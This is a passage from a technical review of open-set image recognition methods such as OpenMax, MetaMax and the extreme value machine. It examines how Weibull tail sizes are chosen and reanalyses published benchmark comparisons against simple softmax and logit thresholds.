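The table shows the distance percentile at which the tail starts. The 1,224 examples come from the class in the OpenMax documentation. A class of 1,300 images would have about 740 correctly classified examples if AlexNet were only as accurate on its training images as on new ones.

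| Tail size η | Start of tail, 1,224 examples | Start of tail, 740 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| 20 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| 50 | 95.9 | 93.2 |
| 200 | 83.7 | 73.0 |

With 740 examples, raising η from 20 to 200 increases the share of training examples with a positive Weibull probability from about 3% to 27%.

This calculation assumes that the curve starts exactly where the tail does. Whether it does depends on how libMR shifts the distances. Bendale and Boult's algorithm stores a shift for each class, but the paper does not give its size. The shift cannot move the smallest tail distance to zero, because a maximum-likelihood Weibull fit takes the logarithm of every value and zero has no logarithm.

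To check whether the size of the shift matters, suppose the 1,224 distances follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. The table compares the exact tail with two Weibull curves that have the same mean and standard deviation as the tail. For the first curve, the distances are shifted so that the smallest in the tail is 1. The second uses unshifted distances for both the fit and the new inputs. Each figure is the share of class members with a Weibull probability of at least 0.5, which would reduce a top-ranked logit by at least half.

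| Curve | η = 20 | η = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tail | 0.8% | 8.2% |
| Weibull, smallest distance moved to 1 | 0.7% | 7.4% |
| Weibull, no shift | 0.6% | 5.8% |

The shift changes the shares somewhat, but in every row the larger tail penalizes about ten times as many known inputs.

Changing η differs slightly from moving a single distance threshold, because a longer tail usually gives a wider curve, so the penalty rises more gradually. A fixed η also affects small classes more than large ones. With a cut-off of 0.5 and a tail of 20, OpenMax rejects about ten training examples per class, which is 0.8% of a class with 1,224 examples but 10% of a class with 100.

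*VAEMax* (2024), which uses OpenMax to detect unknown network attacks, therefore adapts the tail size to the class. It uses 5% of the class's examples or 10 examples, whichever is more, and this worked better than a fixed number in its experiments. A constant 5% violates the condition that the share must shrink as the class grows, but it makes the rejection rate more even across classes. For classes with fewer than 200 examples, the minimum of 10 raises the share above 5%, reaching 25% for a class with 40.

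### Tail-size sweeps for OpenMax

Bendale and Boult tried tail sizes of 10, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50 on ImageNet. As the tail grew, OpenMax rejected more unknown and fooling images, but also more images from known classes. The F-measure fell at tail sizes above 20, and they used 20 in their main experiments.

Tightening a distance threshold should have the same effect, so this result does not show that 20 values give the most accurate Weibull curve. Bendale and Boult also varied the confidence threshold $\epsilon$ at each tail size, but this cannot compensate for a long tail because $\epsilon$ can only add rejections. Comparing the fits would require adjusting the cut-off on $F$ at each tail size so that OpenMax always rejects the same share of known images.

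It is also unclear whether the test images influenced the choice of tail size. According to the paper, the value of 20 came from repeated tuning on a small held-out set. The supplement instead justifies it by the F-measure on validation, fooling and unknown images, the same kinds of images as in the test set. If the test images did influence the choice, OpenMax's reported advantage is somewhat too high.

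Later systems, including *Deep Open Set Identification for RF Devices*, have often kept a tail size of 20, but that can be a very different share of a class depending on the size of the class. Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017), in *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, tested a version of OpenMax whose network also learns an "unknown" class from artificial images. Accuracy on unknown classes kept improving up to a tail size of 60 on MNIST, but large tails worked badly on HASYv2, a collection of handwritten symbols.

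Ge and colleagues suggest that the generated symbols were too poor, but the tail also covered a different share of each class's training images in the two datasets. They trained on 60% of each class, or about 4,200 images per MNIST digit and as few as 300 per HASYv2 symbol. A tail of 60 is about 1.4% of the training images for an MNIST digit and up to 20% of those for a HASYv2 symbol.

The HASYv2 result still contradicts the simple expectation that a longer tail rejects more unknown inputs. One possible reason is that this version also fits a Weibull curve to the artificial "unknown" class. A longer tail can then lower that class's score too, and the published algorithm does not add to that score the amounts it removes from the other classes. With extremely long tails, both this version and ordinary OpenMax rejected more known inputs, though ordinary OpenMax lost more accuracy on them.

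On ImageNet, Bisgin and colleagues found that scores barely moved when they varied OpenMax's other settings at a tail size of 10.

### Meta-recognition with up to half the scores

Tail size is the only parameter of the fit in meta-recognition, and Scheirer and colleagues call its selection very important for accuracy. They observed that the best tail size grows with the gallery. Their plots used the following values:

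| Scores | Tail size | Share of all scores |
|---|---|---|
| BSSR1 faces and fingerprints | 75 | 14.5% |
| FERET faces | 200 | 17% |
| SIFT object matching | 25 to 200 | 5% to 40% |
| Image retrieval | 25 | 50% |

The limit theorems allow the tail to grow with the gallery, but its share of the scores should shrink. The share instead rose slightly between BSSR1, which has 517 scores per query, and FERET, which has roughly 1,200. This is weak evidence about the right rule because the two sets come from different recognizers. A 50% tail is harder to defend as an extreme value model. A curve fitted to it describes the upper half of the scores, and if it works, it does so as a convenient summary of the top answer's competitors.

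The tail size of 200 used for FERET was the one that performed best. The plain threshold had no comparable parameter to tune, so part of the Weibull method's advantage on FERET could come from this tuning.

### Half the training set as a tail

For the extreme value machine, Rudd and colleagues chose a tail size of 75 on letters and 33,998 on ImageNet. The first ImageNet batch had 64,817 training points, so each point's tail contained about half of them. They call this surprising and counter-intuitive.

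Rudd and colleagues chose the tail size by cross-class validation. An automated search tried tail sizes between 100 and 32,000 in 50 iterations, and they multiplied the best one by 1.5 because each round of validation had used only two-thirds of the data. This correction assumes that the best tail size is a fixed share of the training set, which the limit theorems rule out.

Rudd and colleagues defend the result by arguing that a space with more dimensions has more directions in which a class can have boundary points. They divide the tail size by the number of features and the number of classes. They report 0.17 tail points per dimension per class for both ImageNet, with 4,096 features and 50 classes, and letters, with 16 features.

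The ImageNet figure is correct, but the one for letters can be reached only by using the wrong number of classes. Dividing 75 by 16 gives 4.69, and dividing that by 26 letters gives 0.18, but the open-set experiment trained on only 15 letters, which gives 0.31. At a ratio of 0.31, the ImageNet tail would need 64,000 points, slightly more than all the points from the other 49 classes. Even if the ratios matched exactly, two data sets would be weak support for a rule with no derivation.

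The share of 0.5% that they give for letters has the same problem. It compares 75 with the 15,000 training examples of all 26 letters. Fifteen letters have about 8,650 examples, so the tail is nearer 0.9%. (Vignotto and Engelke describe their tail of 22 on the same task as roughly 0.25%, which fits the smaller training set.)

Dimension could still explain part of the difference in another way. If the number of points within a distance $r$ grows like $r^m$, the distance to the τ-th neighbour grows like $\tau^{1/m}$. A tail 450 times as large, roughly the ratio between the two experiments, then reaches 21 times as far in two dimensions but only 36% farther in 20. With high-dimensional features, very different tail sizes may therefore give similar curves, and a small tail may have scored little better than a large one in the search. However, Rudd and colleagues attribute most of the variation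 in performance to τ. They do not report accuracy at different tail sizes on ImageNet, which would show how flat the optimum was.

### Methods that hardly depend on tail size

*MetaMax* (2022) fits a Weibull for each class to the highest logits that the class's examples produce for the wrong classes. In a test with a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, *MetaMax* varied the number of values in the fit:

| Values in the fit | F-measure | AUROC |
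|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7111 | 0.93883 |
| 5 | 0.7111 | 0.93882 |
| 10 | 0.7111 | 0.93881 |
| 20 | 0.7114 | 0.93878 |
| 30 | 0.7109 | 0.93872 |

This stability is a reason to doubt that the shape of the fitted tail matters here. Two values are too few to estimate a shape and a scale reliably, yet they did as well as 30. The test also did not include tails long enough to reach ordinary values. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so 30 values are at most 0.6% of the available logits.

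Vignotto and Engelke tested the GPD classifier on thyroid data with a wider range of tail sizes, from about 16 to 640 neighbours. It performed well over much of this range and best with fairly small tails.

Unlike OpenMax, the GPD classifier corrects for changes in the number of neighbours $k$. Its radius estimates the same quantity for every $k$. For point A in the earlier example, the radius is 0.52 with two neighbours, 0.50 with three and 0.49 with four. The classifier also resets its thresholds for each $k$ so that it rejects the same share of training points. Changing $k$ therefore affects how accurately the classifier estimates the local density but not the intended rejection rate, whereas changing η in OpenMax affects both the estimate and the rejection rate.

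### Choosing the tail with statistical diagnostics

Statisticians often choose a tail by checking whether the fit remains stable as the threshold rises. If excesses over a threshold $u$ follow a GPD, excesses over any higher threshold $v$ do too, with the same shape ξ. For $\xi < 1$, their average is

$$E[X - v \mid X > v] = \frac{\sigma_u + \xi(v-u)}{1-\xi}.$$

This is a straight line in $v$. A mean excess plot shows the observed average excess at each threshold, and the analyst looks for the lowest threshold beyond which the points form a line. The line is flat for an exponential tail and slopes down when ξ is negative. For uniform numbers between 0 and 1, the average excess is $(1-v)/2$, so the whole plot is a line with slope −1/2.

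A parameter stability plot shows the estimated ξ at each threshold. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) advises choosing the lowest threshold above which the estimates are roughly constant, allowing for their uncertainty, and notes that this takes subjective judgement. Estimates at neighbouring thresholds use mostly the same data, so they can look stable even when the model fits badly.

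A Hill plot does the same for the Hill estimator as the number of tail values changes. The estimator assumes a heavy tail, so it would suit the inverse distances in the GPD classifier but not the largest distances in OpenMax, which probably have a shape near or below zero. Belzile and Davison call these plots notoriously difficult to read, because the curve can be as rough as a random walk.

The papers that introduced meta-recognition, OpenMax, the extreme value machine and the GPD classifier show none of these plots. The researchers relied on classification results instead. One obstacle is the number of fits. OpenMax needed 10,000 on ImageNet and the extreme value machine needed even more, which is too many for anyone to inspect them all.

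Automatic methods for choosing the tail size can give very different results. Belzile and Davison applied most of the methods in their review to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padova. Methods based on the GPD chose tails of 34 to 663 values, the largest allowed, but their estimates of the 100-year rainfall were fairly close, from 108 to 125 millimetres. Methods designed for heavy tails, mostly based on the Hill estimator, chose 1 to 665 values, and their estimates ranged from 48 to 348 millimetres. In simulations, no method was best for every distribution, and many returned the lowest candidate threshold.

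Belzile and Davison suggest combining information across related data sets when many of them need thresholds, since similar sets should have similar thresholds. In OpenMax, this could mean using pooled diagnostics to choose one tail share for all classes of similar size. One would still have to choose the cut-off on $F$ separately, because a diagnostic of fit does not determine how many known inputs a system should reject.

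## Weibull fits to activations and reconstruction errors

Tail size matters in OpenMax because it sets how far from the class mean the penalty begins. *MetaMax*, by Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, fits Weibull curves directly to logits, without using class means or distances. Other researchers kept OpenMax's distances but trained the network differently, or modelled a network's errors in reconstructing images. Few of their experiments separate the effect of the extreme value fit from that of the rest of the system.

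### How MetaMax revises the logits

To build the curve for cats, MetaMax pools the non-cat logits of the cat training images and fits a Weibull to the highest values. Each image contributes $K-1$ logits, where $K$ is the number of known classes, compared with one distance in OpenMax. With six CIFAR-10 classes of 5,000 images each, the pool for one class holds 25,000 values.

Lyu and colleagues argue that the extra data make the Weibull parameters more accurate. But their tests of tail size used at most 30 values per fit, so a larger pool makes the tail more extreme without adding values to it. The pool also mixes different distributions. Images of cats probably produce higher logits for "dog" than for "ship", so most of the tail may come from a single wrong class.

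The method assumes that a high logit for a wrong class is a sign of an unusual input. As evidence, Lyu and colleagues plotted SVHN images of one digit and found that those with a higher logit for another digit lay farther from their own class mean. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the other digit's logit is one of the coordinates used to compute the distance.

At test time, MetaMax leaves the highest logit unchanged. The next-highest classes lose part of their logits to the unknown class:

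$$\hat v_j = v_j\,\bigl(1 - r_j F_j(v_j)\bigr), \qquad \hat v_0 = \sum_{j \neq \text{top}} v_j\, r_j F_j(v_j)$$

This is OpenMax's formula, except that it uses the logit $v_j$ instead of the distance $d_j$ and leaves out the top class. MetaMax then applies a softmax and rejects the input if the unknown class has the highest probability. The table shows an invented example with a fox as input, four known classes, and rank weights calculated as in the OpenMax example.

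| Class | Logit | $F_j(v_j)$ | Rank weight | Revised logit | Softmax | MetaMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8 | not used | not used | 8.00 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Dog | 7 | 0.9 | 3/4 | 2.28 | 0.24 | 0.001 |
| Horse | 6 | 0.9 | 1/2 | 3.30 | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| Deer | 5 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 4.00 | 0.03 | 0.007 |
| Unknown | | | | 8.43 | | 0.60 |

MetaMax rejects the fox because several classes have unusually high logits at once. One strong competitor is not enough, because the unknown class can receive at most that competitor's logit, which is lower than the top one. Suppose the logits are 8 for cat, 7.9 for dog, and 1 and 0 for the other two classes, and the dog's Weibull probability is 1. Softmax gives cat a probability of 0.52, which a threshold of 0.6 would reject. MetaMax raises it to 0.89 and accepts the input. The AUROC may be less affected, because the unknown class still gets 0.11, far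 more than for a clear picture of a cat.

MetaMax also lacks OpenMax's protection against extreme activations. If the fox's cat logit were 12 instead of 8, its probability of being unknown would fall from 0.60 to 0.03. This matters for fooling images, which raise one logit this way. Negative logits, however, should cause fewer problems in MetaMax. The tail consists of the highest wrong-class logits, which are usually positive, so a negative logit normally falls below the start of the curve and stays unchanged.

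MetaMax fits the dog curve to the logits that dog pictures produce for cat, horse and deer, but applies it to the fox picture's logit for dog. A curve fitted to the dog logits of pictures of other animals would be a better match. The two curves may be similar if dogs resemble cats about as much as cats resemble dogs, but Lyu and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

Their pseudocode also repeats OpenMax's misprint, which would give the fox a probability below 0.001 of being unknown.

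### MetaMax against its rivals

The main experiment used DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network, and averaged the AUROC over five runs. The table shows selected results, plus a row for the maximum logit score that Vaze and colleagues obtained with a nine-layer network.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-OpenMax | 0.984 | 0.896 | 0.675 | 0.580 |
| Counterfactual images | 0.988 | 0.910 | 0.699 | 0.586 |
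| C2AE | 0.989 | 0.922 | 0.895 | 0.748 |
| CROSR | 0.991 | 0.899 | 0.883 | 0.589 |
| OpenGAN | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.973 | 0.907 |
| MetaMax | 0.997 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.846 |
| Maximum logit, nine layers | 0.993 | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.830 |

The caption in *MetaMax* suggests that all its methods used DenseNet, but the rivals' figures match those in earlier papers. The first two rows are identical to the results of Neal and colleagues, who trained a nine-layer network for only 30 passes through the data. The G-OpenMax row also describes their own variant of that method, not the original. The C2AE row repeats the results of Oza and Patel (2019), in *C2AE*, who used a network similar to Neal and colleagues'. OpenGAN's figures come from Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, who used a ResNet-18 and selected their detector using real outlier images.

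The difference in training could explain much of MetaMax's lead over the older methods. When Vaze and colleagues retrained the counterfactual-image classifier for longer and with more varied images, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.699 to 0.872.

Lyu and colleagues reported no AUROC for a softmax threshold, OpenMax or the maximum logit score on their DenseNet. MetaMax's AUROC on DenseNet is 0.002 to 0.016 higher than that of the maximum logit score on the much smaller network. The random choice of known classes could explain differences of this size, since the standard deviation across such choices was about 0.005 to 0.013 for Vaze and colleagues' softmax baseline on the same four benchmarks. The maximum logit score might have matched or beaten MetaMax on DenseNet.

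It is also unclear what MetaMax's AUROC measures. The supplement to *MetaMax* plots one curve for each known class and one for the unknown class, and links these plots to the AUROCs in the main table. If those AUROCs are averages over all the curves, they mostly measure ordinary classification. For example, six known classes at 0.98 and an unknown class at 0.69 would average 0.94, close to the CIFAR-10 result. Lyu and colleagues don't state which calculation they used in either the paper or the supplement.

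### The comparison on shared networks

The supplement uses F-measure to compare the three methods on the same networks. The table gives the results for DenseNet and VGGNet, an older design. ResNet's results were similar to DenseNet's.

| Network | Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Softmax | 0.644 | 0.682 | 0.547 | 0.512 |
| DenseNet | OpenMax | 0.758 | 0.815 | 0.669 | 0.627 |
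| DenseNet | MetaMax | 0.813 | 0.846 | 0.711 | 0.683 |
| VGGNet | Softmax | 0.623 | 0.671 | 0.528 | 0.496 |
| VGGNet | OpenMax | 0.695 | 0.793 | 0.607 | 0.583 |
| VGGNet | MetaMax | 0.752 | 0.817 | 0.654 | 0.618 |

The softmax baseline probably rejected nothing, at least on MNIST. Lyu and colleagues note that its curve for the unknown class lies exactly on the diagonal, which is chance level. Thresholding the softmax output does far better than chance on these data sets, so the baseline seems to have had no score for "unknown".

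The F-measure on MNIST points the same way. Suppose a classifier labels all six known digits correctly, rejects nothing and spreads the four unknown digits evenly over the six labels. Each known digit then gets an F-measure of 0.75 and the unknown class gets 0, for an average of 0.643. The reported figure for DenseNet is 0.644. (TinyImageNet doesn't fit this explanation, because the same calculation gives only 0.17 there.)

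The comparison with OpenMax is more useful. MetaMax had the higher F-measure in all 12 combinations of network and data set, by 0.024 to 0.066. Its curve for the unknown class was also steeper, which suggests that the gain isn't only due to a better cut-off. However, the supplement doesn't report the area under that curve or how Lyu and colleagues tuned OpenMax. The choice of network mattered about as much as the choice of method, since OpenMax with DenseNet beat MetaMax with VGGNet on three of the four data sets.

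Both methods use Weibull curves, so this comparison cannot show whether the curves help. Testing this would require replacing MetaMax's curves with something simpler, such as a fixed cut-off on the runner-up logits. The simpler version might perform almost as well, since MetaMax did as well with two values in the fit as with 30.

### G-OpenMax and CROSR

In G-OpenMax, a version of OpenMax, Ge and colleagues train a generator on the known classes and use it to produce mixtures of them. They keep the mixtures that an ordinary classifier mislabels, train a new network with these as an extra "unknown" class, and apply the OpenMax step to the network's output.

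The G-OpenMax experiments also tested G-SoftMax, which uses the same artificial images without the OpenMax step. With plain softmax and OpenMax included, the comparison covers all four combinations of the artificial images and the OpenMax step. On MNIST with four unknown digits, G-SoftMax had about the same F-measure as OpenMax, so the images alone helped roughly as much as the OpenMax step alone. G-OpenMax, which uses both, did best. This is evidence that the OpenMax step improves results on handwritten characters, but the step includes distances to class means as well as the Weibull fit. On ImageNet photographs, where the artificial images looked unrealistic, G-OpenMax brought no obvious improvement over OpenMax.

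Neal and colleagues trained a classifier with counterfactual images and no Weibull fit, and it had a higher AUROC than their version of G-OpenMax on all six benchmarks. But the two methods also generated different images, so the result doesn't show that removing the fit helped.

Yoshihashi and colleagues changed the vector OpenMax uses to measure distances. Their system, CROSR, trains a network to classify images and to reconstruct them from compressed features taken at several layers. It appends these features to the logits, because details irrelevant to the known classes may still reveal an unknown one. It then fits the Weibull distributions and revises the logits as OpenMax does.

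The table compares three ways of rejecting unknown images on the same trained networks. The known classes were the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and each value is the average F-measure over four sets of unknown images.

| Network | Softmax threshold | OpenMax | CROSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 layers | 0.648 | 0.663 | 0.731 |
| DenseNet | 0.701 | 0.732 | 0.735 |

The difference between the OpenMax and CROSR scores shows the effect of the added features, which helped the smaller network a lot and DenseNet hardly at all. The difference between softmax and OpenMax is harder to interpret because every method used a cut-off of 0.5, which is lenient for softmax. A classifier that was perfect on the known classes but rejected nothing would score 0.61 on this test, not far below the softmax result for the smaller network. OpenMax beat softmax by just 0.003 on a DenseNet trained only to classify.

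Yoshihashi and colleagues replaced the distance with the output of a one-class SVM, but did not test a cut-off on the raw distance. On MNIST, the SVM raised the F-measure from 0.826 to 0.979 when the unknown inputs were pure noise, and lowered it from 0.793 to 0.702 when they were characters from other alphabets. The choice of distance can therefore make a far larger difference than the 0.003 between softmax and OpenMax on DenseNet.

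### C2AE's threshold on reconstruction errors

C2AE uses extreme value theory only to set a cut-off on the reconstruction error. Oza and Patel first train an encoder and a classifier, then freeze the encoder and train a decoder that receives the encoded image together with a class label. The decoder learns to reproduce the image when the label is correct and to produce an image of something else when it is wrong. At test time, C2AE tries every known label and keeps the smallest reconstruction error. For an unknown class, every label is wrong, so even the smallest error should be large.

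To choose the cut-off $\tau$, Oza and Patel minimize the expected error rate

$$(1-p_u)\,P(\text{match error} > \tau) + p_u\,P(\text{non-match error} < \tau),$$

where match errors come from correct labels, non-match errors come from wrong ones, and $p_u$ is the assumed share of unknown inputs. They fit one GPD to the largest match errors and another to the smallest non-match errors, with the sign reversed. This follows the theory more closely than OpenMax does. They also use the mean excess to find where each tail starts, instead of tuning the tail size on classification results.

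A GPD describes only the values inside a tail. The probability of exceeding $\tau$ is the GPD's result multiplied by the share of all errors that lie in that tail, but the published formula omits this factor. If 5% of match errors and 20% of non-match errors were in their tails, the formula would give match errors four times too much weight relative to non-match errors.

C2AE's AUROCs, including those in the MetaMax comparison, don't depend on the cut-off, so extreme value theory doesn't affect them. Only a separate test on face photographs, with 12 known people and up to 5,705 unknown ones, could show a benefit from the theory. In that test, Oza and Patel used the same trained networks with both cut-offs and found that the GPD cut-off gave a higher F-measure than one estimated directly from the raw errors.

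This is the cleanest ablation of an extreme value fit among these systems, because only the cut-off changed. But Oza and Patel don't explain how they estimated the raw cut-off, so it may have been a weak alternative. In the full version they set $p_u$ to half the openness, which nobody would know in deployment. Fixing $p_u$ at 0.5 removes the need to know the openness and was only slightly worse.

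### Evidential OpenMax

Yang, Han and colleagues combined OpenMax outputs from five different networks in *A Dual-threshold Based Evidential Openmax Approach for Open Set Recognition*. Their method replaces the confidence threshold with two, 0.1 above and 0.1 below the original, and uses these to divide each network's belief between "known", "unknown" and "undecided". It then combines the beliefs with Dempster's rule, which strengthens conclusions the networks agree on.

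| AUROC | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax, one network | 0.688 | 0.807 | 0.799 |
| OpenMax, average of five | 0.753 | 0.862 | 0.845 |
| Evidential OpenMax, five networks | 0.788 | 0.873 | 0.851 |

Most of the improvement came from using five networks, since a plain average achieved between 65% and 88% of it. The experiment doesn't test the Weibull step, because all three versions contain the same one. It also doesn't include an average of five softmax or maximum logit scores for comparison.

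For one network on CIFAR-10, Yang, Han and colleagues also report an area of 0.840 under the curve of CCR against FPR, but an AUROC of 0.688. These results are inconsistent if both use the same score. The first area cannot then exceed the AUROC, because CCR leaves out accepted inputs that the network misclassifies. Yang, Han and colleagues may have used different scores for the two measures, but they don't mention doing so.

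The AUROC of 0.873 on CIFAR+10, even with five networks, is well below the 0.979 that Vaze and colleagues got from the maximum logit of one well-trained nine-layer network. Combining five such networks raised their AUROC on TinyImageNet only from 0.830 to 0.840.

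## Large-scale ImageNet comparisons with simple thresholds

Most of the comparisons so far used small images with few classes, and some compared a new method with results copied from older papers. In 2024, Bisgin and colleagues avoided both problems by training nine networks on ImageNet photographs and applying the same five methods to each: the softmax threshold, the maximum logit score, OpenMax, the extreme value machine (EVM) and a newer method called PROSER.

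### Three protocols and three losses

The data sets came from *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* by Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2023), who chose the classes using WordNet, a hierarchy in which hunting dogs fall under dogs and dogs under animals. Each of their three protocols has known classes, negative classes for training and tuning, and unknown classes that appear only in the test.

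| Protocol | Known classes | Negative classes | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 dogs | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 non-animals |
| P2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals |
| P3 | 151 animals, plants and objects | 97 of the same kinds | 164 of the same kinds |

In P1 the known classes are hard to tell apart but the unknown ones are easy to reject, while P3 is the opposite. According to Palechor and colleagues, earlier ImageNet tests by Rudd and colleagues and by Roady and colleagues (2020) divided the classes at random, so they don't show how much the results depend on how similar the classes are.

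The test set has 50 images per class, so P2 has only 2,750 unknown images. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, a method accepts two or three of them, so the correct classification rate (CCR) at that point is very noisy.

Bisgin and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 for each combination of protocol and loss:

- The softmax loss uses only images of known classes.
- The garbage-class loss adds one output for all negative images, with class weights to keep the many negatives from dominating.
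- The entropic open-set (EOS) loss has no extra output. For a negative image, it rewards the network for giving every known class the same probability, which in P1 is 1/116.

A network can lower the EOS loss on negative images by giving them short feature vectors, which make all the logits small. This increases the difference in feature length that Vaze and colleagues observed in ordinary training.

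In its own training step, PROSER fine-tunes the network on artificial negatives instead of the real negative images. It makes them by mixing the intermediate features of two images from different known classes. It also adds one or more extra logits and uses the largest of these as the score for "unknown". Bisgin and colleagues had to rewrite PROSER's code to use it with their networks.

### Ninety-six settings for OpenMax and none for the thresholds

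OpenMax and the EVM have a tail size and a distance multiplier, the factor that stretches or shrinks the training distances before the Weibull fit. The search covered 96 combinations for OpenMax and 80 for the EVM:

| Method | Setting | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | Tail size | 10, 100, 250, 500, 750, 1,000 |
| OpenMax | Distance multiplier | 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.3 |
| OpenMax | α | 2, 3, 5, 10 |
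| EVM | Tail size | 10, 25, 50, 75, 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 1,000 |
| EVM | Distance multiplier | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 |
| PROSER | Extra logits | 1, 2, 5, 10, 25, 100 |

For each combination, Bisgin and colleagues added up the CCRs at FPRs of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%, and kept the one with the highest total. They used validation images of the negative classes in place of images of unknown classes. The softmax threshold and the maximum logit score have nothing to tune. On the networks trained with the plain softmax loss, OpenMax, the EVM and PROSER therefore had the benefit of images that the thresholds never used.

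The search selected these values:

| Protocol | Loss | OpenMax tail | OpenMax multiplier | α | EVM tail | EVM multiplier | PROSER extra logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Softmax | 1,000 | 2.0 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.4 | 100 |
| P1 | Garbage | 1,000 | 1.5 | 5 | 75 | 0.7 | 2 |
| P1 | EOS | 500 | 2.0 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 5 |
| P2 | Softmax | 1,000 | 2.3 | 10 | 300 | 0.3 | 1 |
| P2 | Garbage | 750 | 1.7 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 5 |
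| P2 | EOS | 500 | 2.0 | 3 | 150 | 0.2 | 10 |
| P3 | Softmax | 750 | 2.3 | 5 | 100 | 0.5 | 10 |
| P3 | Garbage | 1,000 | 2.3 | 2 | 500 | 0.5 | 10 |
| P3 | EOS | 250 | 2.0 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 100 |

Bisgin and colleagues see no clear trend in most of these settings and conclude that every new data set needs its own search.

The OpenMax models use very long tails. Each known class has about 1,000 training images, so a tail of 1,000 covers the whole class. Four of the nine selected models fit the Weibull to practically every distance in the class, and even the shortest tail, 250, covers about a quarter of them. Extreme value theory therefore doesn't explain why these models work.

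The multiplier partly makes up for such long tails. Suppose a curve fitted to a whole class has a shape of 2 and a scale of 0.1. A new image at distance 0.1 gets a Weibull probability of 0.63, which would remove most of its top logit. Doubling the training distances doubles the scale, and the probability falls to 0.22.

Bisgin and colleagues suspect that OpenMax needs the multiplier because they fitted the curves to the network's training images. This is the gap between training and test distances described in earlier sections. They plan to try fitting the curves to validation images instead. Their grid did not include a multiplier of 1, so the comparison does not include OpenMax with unstretched distances.

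### Ties that decided the search

When the top logit is far enough ahead of the others, a computer rounds the softmax probability to exactly 1. If more than 1% of the unknown images score exactly 1, no cut-off can accept just 1% of them. The CCR at an FPR of 1% is then missing, and the search counts it as zero when it applies the selection rule.

This determined the tail size on P2 with the EOS loss. The table compares the selected model to one with a tail size of 10, a multiplier of 2.0 and α = 10.

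| CCR on validation images | FPR 0.1% | FPR 1% | FPR 10% | FPR 100% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail of 500 (selected) | 9.0% | 32.2% | 56.9% | 64.3% | 1.624 |
| Tail of 10 | missing | 33.2% | 58.9% | 66.7% | 1.588 |

The short tail did better at every FPR that both models could reach. It lost because of ties at an FPR of 0.1%, or about eight negative images. Ranking the images by log-odds, computed directly from the logits, would have avoided most such ties.

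With a tail of 10 and a multiplier of at least 1.5, hardly any image is far enough from the class means to lose much of its logit, so OpenMax is almost the same as the softmax threshold. This is probably why OpenMax's other settings made so little difference at that tail size. They matter a great deal with long tails. On the same network, a tail of 1,000 with a multiplier of 1.5 and α = 10 reduced the CCR at 10% FPR to 31.7%.

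The EVM was far less sensitive to tail size. On P1 with the garbage-class loss and a multiplier of 0.7, its total stayed between 1.363 and 1.391 for tail sizes from 25 to 500. Rudd and colleagues had attributed most of the variation in the EVM's performance to tail size, but here the multiplier mattered more. With a tail size of 100, the total rose from 1.088 at a multiplier of 0.2 to 1.391 at 0.7, then fell to 0.623 at 1.0, where ties left only the CCR at 100% FPR in the total. The original EVM halves the distances, which is equivalent to using a multiplier of 0.5. That setting gave a total of 1.354.

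### Results on the test images

The first table shows the CCR for networks trained with the plain softmax loss. Each cell gives the CCR in percent at FPRs of 1% and 10%, in that order. A dash means ties made that FPR unreachable.

| Method | P1 negative | P1 unknown | P2 negative | P2 unknown | P3 negative | P3 unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 19.1 / 44.1 | 31.9 / 55.0 | 11.0 / 33.9 | 18.9 / 44.0 | – / 43.3 | – / 54.0 |
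| Maximum logit | 21.9 / 50.5 | 50.3 / 65.6 | 10.9 / 35.9 | 28.0 / 50.1 | 12.3 / 35.9 | 21.1 / 51.9 |
| OpenMax | 30.9 / 54.3 | 55.4 / 61.6 | 12.3 / 33.7 | 17.3 / 41.6 | – / 43.2 | – / 54.6 |
| EVM | 23.8 / 53.9 | 30.7 / 58.9 | 10.9 / 36.3 | 18.9 / 45.2 | – / 41.5 | 18.2 / 52.4 |
| PROSER | – / 50.2 | – / 58.5 | 13.5 / 39.1 | 22.3 / 47.4 | 16.1 / 43.4 | 24.6 / 51.8 |

The second table shows the same measures for networks trained with the EOS loss.

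| Method | P1 negative | P1 unknown | P2 negative | P2 unknown | P3 negative | P3 unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 60.5 / 68.4 | 40.8 / 66.7 | 36.4 / 60.6 | 23.1 / 47.6 | 38.3 / 65.6 | 29.4 / 56.8 |
| Maximum logit | 66.2 / 68.3 | 49.6 / 67.3 | 40.4 / 60.4 | 26.6 / 49.7 | 37.0 / 65.7 | 25.5 / 55.8 |
| OpenMax | 62.7 / 68.0 | 58.6 / 67.2 | 36.5 / 57.5 | 26.5 / 50.1 | 35.1 / 62.4 | 29.1 / 57.4 |
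| EVM | 17.6 / 60.5 | 3.1 / 60.4 | – / 48.1 | – / 42.3 | – / 55.0 | – / 54.8 |
| PROSER | 63.8 / 69.9 | 49.3 / 68.7 | 39.5 / 58.7 | 28.7 / 50.2 | 32.1 / 64.0 | 25.5 / 55.8 |

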